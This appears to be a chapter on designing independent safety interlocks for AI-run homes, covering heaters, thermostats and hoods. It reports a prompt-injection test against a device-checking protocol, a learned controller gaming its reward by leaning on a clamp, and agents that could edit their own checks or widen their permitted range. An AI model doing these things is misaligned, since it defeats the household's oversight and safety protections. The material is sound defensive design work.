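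Fine Homebuilding's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Cold* (2016) quotes Nest's explanation that thermostats with version 5.1.3 or later might stop responding or fail to charge their batteries properly. One owner had two go dead, woke to a house at 60°F (16°C), and could not turn up the heat by hand. The nine-step restart involved taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it with a USB cable, then charging it again for at least an hour.

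It isn't clear which version introduced the bug. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016) attributed the bug to version 5.1.3 and said it went out in December. Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history* dates that version to 17 November and version 5.1.5 to 10 December, but adds that some updates take weeks to reach every thermostat. It lists a further improvement for unresponsive devices on 21 January.

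Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures* explains that a Nest thermostat protects against freezing by turning on the heating when the home gets too cold, even if someone has set it to Off. This guards against a bad schedule or a mistaken command, but not a flat battery, because the same thermostat has to measure the temperature and switch on the heating.

The columnist considered replacing his Nest with a mechanical thermostat like the one another owner had bought for about $25. Keeping both would be better. An installer can set the mechanical one to around 7°C and connect its contact in parallel with the smart thermostat's, so either can turn on the boiler. The boiler's own overheating cut-out stays in series with both.

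Sharing a device had different effects in the two cases. In the Therac-25, the shared software set up a dangerous combination and failed to stop it. The Nest thermostat did nothing, which would be the right response to a fault in a sauna heater but is wrong for a house in a hard frost. No account of the Nest fault attributes it to the learned part of the thermostat or reports burst pipes, although several mention the risk of them.

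The Nest fault also shows why the AI system and the interlock should not receive updates by the same route. An update can change a protection on purpose as well as by accident. *Freeze Protection Toggle*, a help page from the thermostat maker Mysa, describes a firmware update that added a setting to turn freeze protection on or off, which had previously always been on. The setting may be useful to the owner, but it also gives software a way to disable the protection.

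The simplest remedy is an interlock that accepts new software only through a cable, while someone presses a button on its case. If that is too inconvenient, the household can at least update the interlock and the AI system at different times. Two weeks would barely have been long enough to catch the Nest bug, so a gap of a month or more is sensible. Long delays also postpone security fixes, but these matter much less for an interlock with no network connection.

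### Network and passwords

If the interlock receives its window readings over the home Wi-Fi, any other device on the network can interfere with them. A cheap camera that has been hacked could send false "window open" messages to the hub, which would reach both the assistant and any interlock that takes its data from the hub. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that Anthropic, an AI company, has warned that small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves across poorly secured gadgets. The readings should be protected against ordinary hackers even if this one company's forecast is wrong.

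One defence is to sign each sensor report with a secret key. *TrustEvent* (Reichenbach, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a system for existing home automation platforms, in which small devices near the sensors generate the signatures. A false report without a valid signature then has no effect. Signatures don't stop an intruder from blocking genuine reports, so the interlock still has to treat old readings as unknown. They also can't correct a genuine report that is wrong. For a window a few metres from the hood, a wired sensor avoids most of these problems.

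A shared account can defeat the interlock even on a secure network. If a resident uses one account for the assistant, the hub and the interlock's settings page, anyone who tricks the assistant or guesses the password can change the rule and then switch on the hood. Google's *Nest thermostat Off mode* describes a milder version. On two Nest models, the owner turns off the safety temperatures in the same Google Home app that controls the heating, so one login gives access to both the thermostat and its frost protection.

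A separate password for the interlock helps unless the resident stores it in the browser that an AI agent uses. An interlock with no remote login is safer, because changing a rule, temperature limit or other protective setting then requires a key or a switch on the interlock itself.

### Rules written by a language model

Suppose a house has both an electric cooker and a wood stove, and a resident asks the assistant to write the hood rule. The assistant takes "stove" to mean the cooker and writes "the hood may run if the stove is off or the window is open". Later, with the wood stove burning and the window shut, someone asks for the hood. The assistant makes the same mistake, finds the cooker off, and sends the command. The interlock enforces the rule correctly but still allows the command, because the rule also checks the cooker instead of the wood stove.

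This would still be a common-cause failure even if the sensors, processor and power supply were all separate. Using a different company's model to write the rule may reduce the risk, but models trained on much the same text are likely to share some misunderstandings.

Hong and colleagues point out that several systems presented as having fixed rules for agents still use language models to write or run those rules, and so can't guarantee anything. The objection is stronger for running rules than for writing them, because a model that judges each command can give a different answer every time. Once a model has written a rule, the text stays fixed, and someone can check it once before the interlock uses it.

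The person checking the model's draft should concentrate on which devices and conditions it refers to. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions nobody considered, and that the coding errors in the Therac-25 were fairly unusual. For the hood, leaving out the tumble dryer is a more likely mistake than misplacing an "or". Somebody who knows the house should therefore list the dangers and the devices involved before seeing the draft, because if they only read it, they may overlook whatever the draft leaves out.

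### Where to put a software interlock

A software interlock can run in the agent's own program, on the hub, or in the controller that switches the device's power. Each location exposes it to different failures. The table assumes that a controller in the device has its own wired sensors.

| What happens | Check in the agent's program | Check on the hub | Check in the device's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
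| The model sends a dangerous command | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| An update breaks the agent's program | may get through | blocked | blocked |
| A routine or another assistant sends the command through the hub | gets through | blocked | blocked |
| The maker's app reaches the hood without the hub | gets through | gets through | blocked |
| An intruder takes over the hub | gets through | gets through | blocked |
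| The controller fails or its relay welds shut | hood may keep running | hood may keep running | hood may keep running |

A check in the agent's program is the easiest to add. Hong and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an airline agent could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it was only in the model's instructions. Putting the rule in the code around the model solves that problem. But an agent that can edit files on the computer it runs on may be able to change that code, and the same check must be added to every additional assistant.

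The hub is a better place for the interlock because it handles commands from many sources and already has readings from most of the house, which is why HomeEndorser runs there. But the hub is also the program that an AI system most often has permission to configure, and it tends to be updated often.

The interlock survives the most failures when it runs on the controller that switches the hood's power, provided that the controller's sensors don't report through the hub. If they do, an intruder on the hub can send the controller false readings, and the advantage disappears. Software can't handle the failure in the last row of the table, wherever it runs, so that case requires a second relay or a hardware interlock.

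The placements can work together. In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, Julio describes xZane, a program he has tried on a wheeled robot, a television and a robot vacuum. It checks each command a model proposes against limits the installer has set for the device. Below that, a separate layer reacts only to sensor readings, and neither the model nor xZane can override it. This is one developer's account in a forum. Another participant, whose own safety check flagged about 4% of harmless runs, asked for xZane's false alarm rate. Julio preferred to go through his figures privately, so outsiders can't judge how often xZane blocks harmless commands.

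The controller should enforce the hood's rule, and the agent's program can run a copy of the rule to give quick explanations. If the two versions give different results, the hood runs only if the controller permits it.

### What the AI system may read and request

An independent interlock may lack information that the AI system has. A resident might tell the AI system "I'm about to light the stove", while the interlock's sensor reacts only once the firebox has warmed up. A resident might also have told the AI system that the stove sensor is broken and the stove has been cold for weeks. Without this information, the interlock will sometimes act late or block the hood unnecessarily.

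Much of this information can still be useful if the AI system may only request a safer state. When the resident mentions lighting the stove, the assistant can request that the interlock hold the hood off. The hood may then run only if (not F or W) and not A, where F means there is a fire, W means the window is open, and A means such a request is active. The first part must be true whatever the value of A, so no request from the AI system can permit anything that the original rule forbids. The request also keeps the hood off in the time before the sensor detects the fire.

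An assistant could mistakenly keep the hood off all day this way, so the request should expire after, say, an hour, and a button on the hood should cancel it sooner. Neither expiry nor cancellation creates a danger, since the original rule still applies afterwards.

"Safer" has to have a fixed meaning for each device. Switching the hood off is safe at any time, but shutting the leak valve or stopping the boiler may not be. The designer has to list the requests the interlock will accept and leave out any whose safety depends on the situation.

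The AI system should also be able to read the interlock's status so that it can tell a resident why the hood won't start. An extra contact on the relay can report whether the hood has power, and the controller can send its readings through a one-way output so that a faulty agent can't slow the interlock down with repeated queries.

The broken stove sensor is the harder case because the assistant may well be right that the stove is cold, which would justify allowing the hood to run. But if the interlock accepted that information from the assistant, a misheard sentence or a planted instruction could disable the protection and start the hood at the same time. The resident can open the window until someone replaces the sensor, which is inconvenient in winter but prevents the assistant's mistakes from affecting the interlock.

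## Protection ranges that learned components cannot change

An interlock depends on numerical settings as well as on sensors and relays. For example, an AI system that can raise the temperature at which a safety cutoff trips can disable the cutoff without touching the wiring. Yet the household may want the AI system to choose some values, such as how hot to make the water while electricity is cheap. The solution is to let it choose only within a narrow range, well inside the range that the protection enforces.

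### Three nested spans in a water heater

A home might have a 200-litre hot-water cylinder with a 3-kilowatt electric element. Legionella bacteria, which cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply in lukewarm water, so the usual advice is to store hot water at 60°C or above. Water at 60°C can scald skin within seconds, so a mixing valve adds cold water on the way to the taps. If that valve fails, hotter stored water causes worse burns.

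Real products differ, but suppose the AI system may set a heater's target temperature anywhere from 60 to 65°C. This is its operating range, the values it may choose freely. The heater's firmware, its built-in software, accepts targets from 55 to 70°C and refuses all others, whoever sends them. A thermal cut-out with its own sensor cuts the current to the heating element at 80°C. The protection range is the span of values outside which a protective device acts, which here is everything below 80°C. The term also covers the settings that fix this span, since changing them moves the limit.

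The cut-out temperature has to be far enough above the highest target that ordinary errors don't trip it. Warming the whole cylinder by one degree takes about 0.23 kilowatt-hours, so the element heats the water by about 13°C an hour. If the controller reads the temperature every ten minutes, the water can overshoot by about 2°C before the controller reacts. A sensor that reads 2°C low adds another 2°C. With a target of 70°C, the water may therefore reach 74°C, which leaves 6°C before the cut-out acts. If the firmware accepted a target of 78°C, the cut-out would trip in normal use.

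The AI system's range ends at 65°C, although the firmware would accept 70°C. Residents can still choose 70°C when they have guests, but a request for 70°C from the AI system means something has gone wrong. If the check on the AI system fails, the firmware limit still applies.

The cut-out protects only against water that is too hot. If the element burns out, the water cools to a temperature at which bacteria grow, and switching the heater on cannot reheat it. That danger develops over days, so an alarm is usually enough.

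### Locking the limits

The strongest protection against changing a limit over the network is to provide no command that changes it. The device reports the limit as a read-only value, so the AI system can take it into account but can't alter it. However, a firmware update can still change the limit.

Signed updates protect against forged firmware. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the device installs only versions whose signature matches. The device should also refuse older versions, because one with a looser limit would still have a valid signature. A signature proves where the software came from but not that its limits are right, so an update can still introduce a bug or a new setting, as Nest's and Mysa's did.

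Installer codes are a weaker form of protection. Many devices protect their technical menu with a four-digit code, often a factory default that an AI system can look up in the manual. Even if the code is secret, a program that tries one code per second can try all 10,000 in less than three hours. A code is adequate if someone has to type it on the device itself, but a device that accepts it over the network should at least block further attempts after a few wrong ones.

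A physical switch inside the case is harder to bypass. In some car chargers, the installer uses one to limit the current to what the cable can safely carry. Suppose the switch is set to 32 amps and the circuit has a 40-amp breaker. An energy manager might have an operating range of 6 to 24 amps, which is enough to charge a car overnight. The switch limits the charger to 32 amps whatever command the energy manager sends. The breaker is a poor substitute for the switch because it reacts slowly to small overloads. A 40-amp household breaker of the usual European type may carry 45 amps for an hour without tripping while the cable heats up.

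### The limits of a Matter thermostat

Matter, a shared standard for smart-home devices from different manufacturers, defines thermostat limits at several levels. The rules described here come from version 1.5.1, as reproduced in Matter.js, an open-source implementation. The latest version in the Matter Handbook is 1.6.0, published in June 2026. Matterbridge's *Matter 1.6.0*, which summarizes the changes between the two versions, lists nothing new about thermostat limits.

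A Matter thermostat has one target temperature for heating and one for cooling. The manufacturer fixes absolute limits for both, and the owner can set narrower limits within them. A thermostat that switches automatically between heating and cooling also enforces a minimum gap between the two targets. Without this gap, a room with both targets at 22°C could alternate between heating and cooling all day.

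The table lists the default values and the rights a program needs to change them, as defined by the Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021), the industry body behind Matter. All entries come from revision 7 of the thermostat's definition except the one for the gap, which reflects the newer rule.

| Value | Default | Who may change it over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits | heating 7–30°C, cooling 16–32°C | nobody |
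| Adjustable limits | same as the absolute limits | a program with the "manage" right |
| Target temperatures | heating 20°C, cooling 26°C | a program with the "operate" right |
| Minimum gap | 2.5°C | nobody |
| Correction to the measured temperature | 0°C | a program with the "manage" right |

Matterbridge gives the current revision as 11, so a developer should check that the rights are still the same in that revision. Google's developer reference also lists the absolute limits as read-only. In the text for version 1.3, which Matter.js also reproduces, a program could change the gap, and the thermostat would move the targets to fit. In version 1.5.1, the thermostat silently ignores any attempt to change the gap.

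An AI system with only the "operate" right can choose target temperatures but can't widen the adjustable limits. These limits match the absolute ones until someone narrows them, so at first the AI system can set heating anywhere from 7 to 30°C. The specification describes the adjustable limits as a way to save power, for example in commercial buildings, but they work equally well for defining an operating range.

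In practice, this protection depends on the hub. The thermostat checks the rights of the hub that sends a command, but cannot identify the assistant or resident that issued it. The hub that added the thermostat to the network normally has full rights, so the assistant can widen its own operating range unless the hub withholds the "manage" right from it.

The sensor correction, in the last row of the table, is the easiest setting to overlook. It lets a user adjust for a sensor that reads slightly wrong. If a program sets it to −5°C, the thermostat reads a room at 35°C as 30°C. With a heating target of 30°C, it then heats the room to 35°C without breaking any limit. Before revision 8, the specification kept the correction between −2.5 and 2.5°C, but it now leaves the range to the manufacturer. Anyone who locks a temperature limit therefore has to lock the correction too. The water heater's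 cut-out avoids this problem because no program can adjust its sensor.

According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, a hub can now send a thermostat a suggestion instead of a command. The suggestion refers to one of the thermostat's presets, such as a stored setting for sleep, and expires after a time. The thermostat compares it with the user's preferences and recent manual changes, and gives a standard explanation if it doesn't follow the suggestion. An AI system that could only make suggestions would be limited to a short list of presets, which is a very narrow operating range. But suggestions exist for comfort and energy saving, and they restrict the AI system only if the hub also blocks its direct commands.

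### Clamping or rejecting a value

When an AI system proposes a value outside its range, the device can replace it with the nearest permitted one. Engineers call this clamping and write it as

a' = min(max(a, low), high)

where a is the proposed value and a' is the value the device uses. With the water heater's operating range of 60 to 65°C, a proposal of 80°C becomes 65°C, one of 40°C becomes 60°C, and one of 62°C stays the same. The alternative is to reject the proposal, keep the old value and return an error.

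Clamping can hide a mistake. Suppose a resident asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit (about 22°C), and the assistant sends 72 to a thermostat that works in Celsius. A thermostat that clamps to Matter's default limit heats the room to 30°C, and if it reports success, the assistant tells the resident that the change worked. A thermostat that rejects the command stays at 20°C and gives the assistant a chance to notice the wrong unit.

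Rejection therefore suits commands from a language model, which arrive one at a time and which the model can correct after an error message. Clamping is better for a learned controller that sends a new number every few minutes and cannot interpret an error message, because a device that rejected those numbers would keep using an old value while conditions in the house changed. A clamp should still report the value it used, so that other programs don't rely on the requested one.

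Under Matter 1.5.1, a thermostat handles disallowed values in several ways. It rejects a target outside the adjustable limits with an error, but it clamps a correction outside the supported range and reports success. If a new heating target is too close to the cooling target, the thermostat moves the cooling target, even if the program set only the heating target. For example, with the default settings, raising the heating target from 20 to 25°C pushes the cooling target from 26 to 27.5°C.

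Older devices may behave differently. According to a comment in BoxMatrix's *thermostat server*, a copy of Matter thermostat code from 2024, the specification did not define what happens when a target exceeds its limit, and this code clamps the target. It first clamps the adjustable limits to the absolute ones, then clamps the target to the adjustable limits. This order prevents a faulty adjustable limit of 40°C from letting a cooling target of 40°C through. A hub that supports both kinds of thermostat should read the target back after every change.

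A clamp can also fail when its input isn't a valid number. Many programming languages have a special value for the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Every comparison with this value is false, so in Python the formula above returns it unchanged. The program has to check for a valid number before clamping and use a safe default if there is none.

Finding the nearest permitted combination is harder when several values are linked. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling controllers, describes software that corrects an AI system's proposals in this way. In a power-grid example, the corrected proposals still broke a voltage limit by up to about 1% of the normal voltage. This was acceptable for the grid, but according to the review, such software can't guarantee the limits without a fallback. With yes-or-no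 states, several permitted combinations may be equally near. The hood's forbidden combination, for example, is one change away from three permitted ones, so the rule has to name the hood as the device that stops.

### When a controller leans on its limit

A learned controller can learn to ignore a limit that a clamp enforces. Many such controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Suppose the reward rises with the amount of cheap electricity the controller stores as hot water. Heating the 200-litre cylinder from 65 to 80°C would store another 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so without the clamp a higher target would earn more reward. With the clamp, a target of 90°C is lowered to 65°C and earns the same reward as a target of 65°C, so training does not discourage the higher target. The controller may end up choosing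 90°C whenever electricity is cheap, which leaves the clamp to set the temperature in routine operation.

Nobody notices because the water is at a permitted temperature. But if an update removes the clamp or a technician raises its limit to 70°C, the target rises the same day. The household has also lost a layer of protection, because the controller no longer stays within the permitted range by itself.

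Relying on a protective device for routine control is even worse, because it multiplies the number of demands. Suppose a cut-out fails to open once in 1,000 demands. If the only demand comes from a thermostat that sticks once in ten years, a dangerous failure happens on average once in 10,000 years. If a controller heats the water to the cut-out temperature every day, there are 365 demands a year, and the average falls to less than three years. The household would notice if the cut-out needed a manual reset, but with a self-resetting cut-out or a software limit, the daily trips could continue unnoticed for years.

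Penalising large corrections (the difference between a and a') in the reward encourages the controller to stay inside its range, but the clamp is still needed. The review of building controllers points out that reward penalties give no hard guarantee at each step, since a trained controller can still output a penalised action.

The device that enforces the limit should record how often it intervenes and by how much, in a log that the AI system can't erase. A few corrections a month are normal. If the number rises suddenly, an update may have changed the controller or a sensor may have drifted. If the controller outputs a value above the limit every night, somebody should retrain it or check whether its operating range is sensible. Raising the limit would stop the warnings without fixing the problem, and the equipment would run closer to its cut-out point.

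Counting how often the protection trips is useful because there is a margin between the operating range and the protective device's trip point. Without that margin, every small error would trip the protection, and it would be hard to tell a controller that regularly relies on the limit from one that occasionally overshoots.

### Hard limits in studies of learned heating

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared learned heating control in an occupied house with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the building. A simple program blocked every temperature target below 17°C from either controller, and the thermostat's firmware had its own limits. The learned controller began by imitating recorded behaviour, so it didn't have to start by trying random settings on the residents.

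The researchers write that the 17°C limit kept the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures, whatever the controller did. That is true of the controller's choices, but the limit only restricts the target temperature. If the boiler fails during a frost, the pipes can freeze while the target stays at 17°C, so the house still needs a separate low-temperature alarm. The design is otherwise a good model for a home, because the limit is a few lines of ordinary code and works the same way for both controllers.

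Another approach is to prove that the trained controller itself stays within limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained for homes with several heating zones. One reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with a rule-based controller. After training it, the researchers calculated how strongly its output could react to a change in its input, and used this to show that temperatures starting within the limits would stay there, with a margin of about 2°C. A second controller, trained by a different method, cut energy use by 27.6%, but the paper's summary reports this proof only for the first.

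A proof of this kind covers situations that the tests did not include, but it applies only to a particular controller in a mathematical model of the building. If the controller keeps learning after installation, someone has to repeat the proof, and the model may not account for a window left open in January. A clamp needs no new proof when the controller changes, although it limits only the command and not the resulting temperature. I would want the clamp in either case and treat the proof as an extra.

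*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) places a filter between a learned controller and a heat pump, and the filter adjusts each command that would break a limit. These limits come from an agreement with the electricity grid about when the heat pump may use power, so "safe" in the title of such a study may not refer to the residents' safety. The same kind of filter could enforce a temperature limit, but the study's results provide little evidence of whether it would protect anyone from scalding or frost.

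### The Device Context Protocol

Language models make different mistakes from heating controllers, and ranges catch only some of the language models' mistakes. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) presents a system that checks a model's commands before they reach small devices such as lamps and sensors. A file for each device lists the available commands, the unit and permitted range of every value, and the permission each command requires. The Bridge, a program on the host computer, refuses any command that doesn't match this file. It can also have a device report the likely result of a command without carrying it out.

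Yang tested the system on a smart-lamp set-up with commands to set the brightness, set a text label and reboot. He gave five language models 60 prompts, with three attempts at each, designed to cause six kinds of error: values out of range, wrong units, wrong data types, unknown commands, commands without permission, and prompt injections. The models produced 675 usable commands. Yang ran these recorded commands through the Bridge and three other checking systems, so the test measured what each system would refuse, not what a lamp in a home would do.

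The models tried to reboot the lamp 138 times without permission, and the Bridge refused every attempt. It did not have to judge whether the requests were reasonable, since the models lacked the required permission. Two systems based on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to tools, had no such permission system and refused no reboot attempts.

The prompt injections led to 160 commands. In 7 of them, the model followed the planted instruction and tried to reboot the lamp, and the Bridge refused all 7. In the other 153, the model put the planted text into the lamp's label. The Bridge refused 118 of these because the text was too long or contained forbidden characters, and accepted the other 35. Altogether it refused 125 of the 160 commands, or 78%, while the two systems without permissions refused 2. A strange label is harmless on a lamp, but an assistant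 that later reads the label could follow the planted text as an instruction.

The Bridge refused only 11% of the commands in the out-of-range tests and 6% in the tests with wrong units. Some of the other commands passed because the models had already brought the value into range. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, for example, they usually sent 100. This keeps an impossible command from reaching the device, but the range check then cannot detect the original mistake.

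There is reason for some caution about the 78% figure. In an early run, the Bridge refused only 30% of the injected commands because it had no rules for text. Yang then added limits on length and content, but the later test reused the same attack templates, so a new type of attack might succeed more often. The paper is also inconsistent in places, and one caption still gives 50% instead of 78%. Yang designed the system and is the paper's only author. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

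A well-written description in OpenAPI, an older format for web services, produced the same refusal rates. The protection therefore comes from stating permissions and limits explicitly. This protocol's own advantage is that it fits on a very small device, adding 27.6 kilobytes of program code and needing 0.6 kilobytes of working memory. The checks caused no measurable delay.

The devices rely on the Bridge to check permissions, so an intruder who takes over the host computer can send any command the devices accept. An optional signature on each message stops other machines on the same cable or network from sending false commands, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the Bridge. The protocol is therefore a good way to enforce an AI system's operating range, but the protection range still needs a limit in the device.

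### Permitted values that form a forbidden combination

Separate ranges for each device cannot express the hood rule, because they allow every combination of the values they permit. A hood speed of 60%, a shut window and a stove at full heat are each within range, but together they put fumes in the kitchen. Separate ranges can exclude that combination only by forbidding one of these three settings altogether.

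Electric current creates the same problem. Suppose a house has a 60-amp main fuse. The car charger draws 32 amps, the cooker 20 and the heat pump 16. Each is within its own limit, but together they draw 68 amps. Yang's protocol can't detect this because it checks each device's command separately. Yang acknowledges that the protocol can't treat commands to several devices as a single operation, and leaves this for a later version.

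Making one device's limit depend on the others solves this problem. A sensor on the main supply measures what the rest of the house is drawing, and the charger may use whatever remains of the 60 amps, up to its own limit of 32. With the cooker and heat pump on, 24 amps remain. If less than 6 amps remain, the charger stops, because cars generally can't charge at a lower current. The AI system may choose any current below the limit, but it cannot influence the calculation.

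The hood rule fits the same scheme. While the stove is burning and the window is shut, the hood's upper limit is zero, and the clamp turns any higher command into "off". With a variable-speed hood, the limit could rise as the window opens. Under the formula in the German approval for window switches, an opening of 300 square centimetres would allow 120 cubic metres of air an hour, a little over half of the modest hood fan's full-speed flow. The approval covers only switches that turn the hood on or off, so an installer would have to confirm a variable limit by measuring the pressure in the room. Like any trip, the limit must also take effect when somebody pushes the window nearly shut.

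## Checking the interlock's logic against every combination

An interlock that varies the hood's limit or remembers a past event has more logic than a single relay, so it can contain more mistakes. It still has few enough inputs that a program can test every combination of them. Nobody can test a language model this way, because its possible inputs are practically endless and it may respond differently to the same input.

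### All the inputs of the hood rule

The hood rule has eight input combinations, and the table lists the correct answer for each. A test program runs the interlock's logic on all eight and compares the results with the table. If they all match, the logic is correct for every combination.

A real interlock has a few more inputs. A sensor reading can be missing or too old, so F and W can each be yes, no or unknown. With H, this makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. Including whether the assistant has asked to keep the hood off doubles them to 36. Even if the stove sensor instead sends a raw temperature with 4,096 possible values, a computer can test all of the roughly 49,000 combinations in less than a second.

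The expected answers have to come from the table. If the programmer generates them from the interlock's own formula, any mistake in the formula appears in both the expected and actual answers, and the test passes.

Testing each combination once is enough only if the interlock's output depends on nothing else. The sauna rule also depends on D, the stored record of whether someone has opened the door. Its test has to combine both values of D with each of the four relevant events, making eight cases: the door opening, a press of the button, a power cut and a request for remote start. Timers and retry counters add many more stored values to test, so a designer who wants a complete check should limit what the interlock stores.

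### What 1,000 faultless trials show

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts, and a home assistant's input is far longer than that, so a tester can only try a sample of the possible inputs.

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 different requests to run the hood while the stove is burning and the window is shut, and the model refuses every time. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

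(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would pass this test about once in 20 attempts.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

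A failure rate of 0.3% is high for a safety device. In a home with 25 demands a year, it means one failure every 13 years on average. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Testing one sentence a thousand times doesn't meet this condition, because the results show almost nothing about how the model handles other sentences. The test requests must also resemble those the model will receive in the home. Results from requests in calm, clear English are little help in predicting how the model will handle a shouted request in another language or a note planted by a stranger.

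The calculation is also invalid if a developer picks the best of several results. If the developer tries 20 versions of the model's instructions and each version fails 0.3% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 1,000 trials.

The result of the trials no longer applies once the model changes, and the household may not know when that happens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put a new version behind the same model name without notice. OpenAI includes a "system fingerprint" in its responses to help customers track such changes, but someone would still have to repeat the trials after each one. By contrast, testing every combination again after a change to the interlock's program takes only a moment.

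### Why a model can answer the same input differently

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tests agents at a temperature of 1.0, the default at most providers, to measure them as people use them.

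Language models often give different outputs for the same input, even at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, gave different outputs in about a quarter of exact repeats at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, did so in less than a tenth.

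Part of the cause is rounding, which can make the result depend on the order of the additions. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the batch's size determines how the chips divide up the sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one, and everything after it can change. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

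Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, now offers repeatable output based on this work.

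In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often a small model's winning token changed when it processed texts in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the token changed in 320 of 32,640 steps, or about 1%. It changed in 45 steps in a more precise 16-bit format and in none with 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computing.

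They also found that, with texts of 512 tokens, one model's scores did not change at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the steps showed differences in batches of 8 or 16. Somebody who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced the problem by training models further to give their first choice a clearer lead over the alternatives. The share of generated texts that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on maths problems also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

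Most changed tokens alter only the wording. They can affect the hood when the model gives nearly equal scores to sending the command and asking the resident first. Other users' requests don't affect a model that runs on the household's own computer and handles one request at a time, but new software or a new graphics card can still change its scores.

Even if the model's output were perfectly repeatable, a developer could not check it completely. Repeatability would help the developer reproduce a mistake, but not predict how the model would respond to a sentence nobody has tried. The model might always refuse "turn on the hood" but still accept "get some air moving in here" every time.

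### How the number of combinations grows

Fixed rules also become hard to check if there are enough devices. Menezes and colleagues give the example of a home with 30 devices, each with four states, such as high, medium, low and off. It has 4³⁰ combinations, or more than 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million a second would need over 36,000 years to test them all.

Small interlocks make it practical to check every combination. Ten separate interlocks, each with three four-state devices, have 10 × 4³ = 640 combinations in total. The test of the hood's interlock can leave out the coffee machine if the two aren't connected. When someone changes the sauna's interlock, only that one needs rechecking.

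Testing each interlock separately works only if the interlocks are independent. If one interlock limits the sauna heater's current and another blocks its remote start, they control the same device, and a tester has to check them together. The same is true if one interlock changes a value that another reads. With one large rule set for the whole house, it is much harder to see which rules affect each other.

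### Rules that contradict each other

Some homes will still have rules that connect many devices. Knox, a program by Menezes and colleagues, checks such rules when a user enters them. Users write the rules in a language called Safron, which the earlier hood rule also used. Besides IF–THEN and AT MOST, they can combine comparisons such as "thermostat<80" with AND, OR, NOT, ELSE, AT LEAST and EXACTLY. Knox rewrites "exactly two" as "at most two and at least two".

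Knox then gives all the rules to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver, which looks for a combination of device states that satisfies every rule. If one resident requires the thermostat to stay above 60°F and another requires it to stay below 55°F, no such combination exists, and no routine could be safe. The solver finds this conflict from the comparisons without trying every combination.

This test is easy to pass, because a house with everything switched off often satisfies all the rules. So a designer should also check whether the house can still do what people need. For example, to find out whether the hood can ever run while the stove is burning, the designer adds "hood on and stove burning" as a temporary rule and runs the solver again.

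In the earlier example, the air conditioner needs a closed window and bleaching needs an open one. Four of the eight combinations of air conditioner, window and bleaching satisfy both rules, so the rules pass Knox's test. However, none of the four has the air conditioner running during bleaching.

APEX, the earlier system that closes the window so the air conditioner can run, doesn't detect this. According to Menezes and colleagues, it doesn't account for each rule's contrapositive. "If the air conditioner is on, the window is closed" also means that if the window is open, the air conditioner is off. Bleaching requires an open window, so it also requires the air conditioner to be off. The only correct response is to refuse the command until the bleaching is over and the fumes have gone.

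Any program that automatically changes devices to satisfy a rule can make this mistake. Before it closes a window or opens a valve, it has to check the resulting combination against every other rule involving that device. If every possible correction breaks one of those rules, it should refuse the original command.
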